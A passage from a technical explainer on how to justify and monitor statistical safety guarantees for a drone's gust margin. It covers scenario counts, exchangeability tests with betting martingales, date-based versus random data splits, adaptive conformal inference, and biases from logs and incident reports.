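A large N can also come from a generator of artificial scenarios. *Emissions and electricity costs of residential PV-battery systems* (2026) reports that the 2008 theorem requires 13,975 scenarios for ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵, and therefore uses 14,000 generated ones. That requirement is correct for about 90 variables, but the model has a few hundred. Even 200 variables would require more than 26,000 scenarios. With enough scenarios, the bound would still apply only to the generator's distribution, not to real households.

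### Splitting a record at random or by date

Suppose a record contains 2,292 gusts, and the mean rises from 10 to 20 centimetres halfway through. If the engineer sets the margin from the first half and tests it on the second, it fails on 2.6% of the test gusts on average, or about 30.

Suppose the engineer instead shuffles the record before dividing it, so that both halves contain the same mixture of old and new gusts. By symmetry, each test gust exceeds the margin with probability 1/1,147, so the engineer expects one failure instead of 30. The shuffled test correctly estimates how the margin would perform if the same period happened again, but it does not reveal the change. If the mean doubles once more, to 40 centimetres, the margin from the shuffled half will fail on about 3.7% of flights, and the split by date would have given a much better warning of this.

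*When Does Risk-Controlled Throughput Forecasting Actually Control Risk?* (2026) reports the same effect in real data from a satellite link. It reproduces a forecasting method that is meant to overestimate the link's throughput at most 35% of the time. Using the same data and settings, the method met this target in all three tests when the data were split randomly, but failed all three when they were split by date, overestimating throughput 39.1% of the time on average. The method's guarantee comes from conformal prediction instead of scenario theory, but both guarantees need the test data to be exchangeable with the earlier data.

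A split by date tests only the changes that occurred between the two periods. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses dates that include a severe change. Its models train on supply-chain data from before February 2020, and the test data begin after July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such a test shows how a method performs under a disruption of that size. However, the researchers chose the dates knowing when the disruption had occurred, while an engineer designing for next year doesn't know when one will occur.

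### Betting against exchangeability

An engineer can also test the record without computing a design. A simple test checks where the strongest gusts fall in the record, since they determine the margin. If 1,146 gusts are exchangeable, the ten strongest are equally likely to be anywhere in the record. The probability that all ten fall in the second half is about one in 1,000, so finding them all there is strong evidence that the wind has changed. The engineer must choose the test before looking at the data, and the gusts must be in their original order, because shuffling them would hide any change in the wind.

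This test gives one answer at the end of the record. To test gusts as they arrive, the engineer can use a test martingale, a running bet against exchangeability at fair odds. Suppose the engineer has 1,146 recorded gusts and starts with a capital of 1 when the drone enters service. After each flight, the engineer ranks the new gust by strength among all the gusts so far, including itself. If the total is odd, a coin toss assigns the middle rank to the stronger or weaker half. Under exchangeability, the new gust is in the stronger half with probability 1/2, whatever the earlier ranks were.

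The engineer bets that the wind has become stronger. The capital is multiplied by 1.4 if the gust is in the stronger half and by 0.6 if it is in the weaker half. These factors average 1, so the capital does not grow on average if the gusts are exchangeable. Suppose that 8 of the first 10 gusts are in the stronger half. The capital is then

1.4⁸ × 0.6² ≈ 5.3.

If the next ten flights give the same result, the value reaches about 28. With ten strong and ten weak gusts in 20 flights, it would have fallen to 0.17.

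By Ville's inequality, the probability that the capital ever reaches c is at most 1/c under exchangeability. A capital of 20 is enough for evidence against exchangeability at the 5% level, and the capital here is 28. The engineer may check the capital after every flight and stop at any time, because the inequality covers the whole sequence. Vovk calls a statistic of this kind an e-value, a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true.

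If the mean gust doubles when the drone enters service, a new gust is in the stronger half about 70% of the time, and the capital typically reaches 20 after about 35 flights. But an increase in the frequency of rare storms would hardly affect this bet if most gusts stayed the same. To detect that increase, the engineer would have to bet on the highest ranks and wait for enough storms.

### What a passed test leaves open

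Small changes are hard to detect even when they matter. If the mean of exponential gusts rises by 10%, a violation probability of 1% becomes 1.5%. Even someone who knew both distributions exactly and bet optimally would need about 640 flights on average to reach a capital of 20, or 21 months at one flight a day. An engineer who doesn't know how the wind has changed will need longer.

Tests of the finished design have similar limits. Suppose 300 new, independent flights produce no violations. By the fresh-sample formula, a design with V = 1% would pass with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the engineer can exclude rates of 1% or more with 95% confidence. But a design with V = 0.5% would pass 22% of the time. For a required rate of 0.01%, 300 flights are far too few, since the engineer would need 29,956 without a violation to reach the same confidence. The evidence is weaker still if the 300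 flights all took place in the same few days of weather.

Some failures of the assumption cannot be detected in the record. Suppose an engineer wants a guarantee for both calm and windy sites but has a record from only one calm site. The gusts in that record are i.i.d. given the hidden regime, so nothing in it looks wrong. The general reason, as Vovk explains, is that a test that rarely rejects i.i.d. data, whatever their distribution, also rarely rejects a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. To see the difference between sites, the engineer needs records from other sites rather than a longer record from the same one.

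Tests of past gusts also cannot show that next year's gusts will follow the same distribution. Vovk cites an early version of this objection from Leibniz, who wrote to Jacob Bernoulli that causes do not remain constant and so probabilities do not either. An engineer who expects the distribution to stay the same needs either a reason from outside the record, such as knowledge of the local climate, or a bound on how much the distribution could change.

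### Monitoring violations in use

Since the record can't settle the question, the engineer should keep collecting evidence after the drone enters service. A bet can directly test the claim that V is at most 1%. The engineer starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 3 after a flight with a violation and by 0.97/0.99 after any other flight. If the probability of a violation, given all earlier flights, never exceeds 1%, the capital does not grow on average. If the true rate is 3%, the capital reaches 20 after about 230 flights, about seven of them with violations.

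The timing of violations matters as well as their frequency. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (Cai, Haugh and Li, 2026) describes how risk managers backtest forecasts of financial losses. Classic tests check whether losses exceed the forecast at the right rate and whether these exceedances are independent. Three violations in 300 flights fit a rate of 1%. But if they occurred on three consecutive flights, independence is very doubtful, because three randomly placed violations would be consecutive only once in about 15,000 cases. Cai and colleagues recommend going back one day at a time and comparing each prediction with what happened, which they say is not yet standard practice for financial stress tests.

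The engineer can also let violations adjust the design. Principato and Stoltz (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*, study methods that change a prediction set after each success or failure, so that the long-run failure rate is right for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. For the drone, the engineer could raise the margin by 19.8 centimetres after each violation and lower it by 0.2 centimetres after every other flight. Over T flights with K violations, the margin changes by 20K − 0.2T centimetres. If it starts at 76 centimetres and no gust exceeds 200, it can never rise above 220, so

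20K − 0.2T ≤ 144, and hence K ≤ 0.01T + 7.2.

Over a long run of flights, the violation rate therefore approaches at most 1%, even if the gusts are dependent and their distribution keeps changing. But this does not give the probability of a violation on the next flight, and all seven extra violations could occur in the first stormy week. The method also adjusts in response to failures, which is acceptable for forecasts but not for collisions. For the drone, it would make more sense to apply the method to a warning threshold well inside the margin.

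### How the record came about

The best support for the assumption often comes from how the engineer collected the data. Suppose the engineer picks 1,146 hours of a year at random and measures one gust in each. The scenarios are then independent draws from the hours of that year, even though the wind in neighbouring hours is nearly the same, because a random number generator chose the hours. The margin is large enough for at least 99% of the hours in that year, with β = 10⁻⁵, whereas 1,146 readings from 20 days gave almost no assurance. Random selection of the hours does not justify extending the guarantee to another year.

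Resetting the system before each run removes a different kind of dependence. If an engineer tests a drone ten times in a row, a hot battery or a badly calibrated sensor can affect all ten runs. Cooling the battery and recalibrating the sensor before each run prevents this. The runs can still share the same weather, so they also need to take place on different days.

A written operating range makes it more plausible that future disturbances will resemble the recorded ones, and it shows which flights the guarantee is meant to cover. For example, the operator could launch only when the forecast wind is below 10 metres per second, both while collecting data and afterwards. The rule must use only information available before launch. If the operator breaks the rule on 3% of later flights, the total violation probability rises by at most 3 percentage points, provided that conditions within the range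 stay the same.

Logs that an operator kept for other purposes are a weaker basis. Pilots may have flown mostly in good weather, and instruments may fail when conditions are worst. Suppose the strongest 1% of gusts always disable the wind sensor. The margin will never cover them, however long the log is, and the true violation probability will be at least 1%. If the sensor fails in only half of those gusts, they appear in the log at about half their true frequency. No event is more than about twice as likely in reality as in the log, so the engineer can correct for the loss with M = 2. The engineer must know how often the sensor fails to do this, so the log should include flights with missing data.

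Incident reports have the opposite bias, because they include only flights on which something went wrong. A margin computed from 1,146 independent incidents covers at least 99% of incidents of the same kind, with β = 10⁻⁵. To turn this into a rate per flight, the engineer needs to know how many flights took place and whether operators reported every incident. If one flight in 500 leads to an incident and the margin is large enough for all the others, the violation probability is at most 1% of 1/500, or one in 50,000. If operators left out incidents they blamed on freak weather, the reports lack the gusts that should have set the margin.
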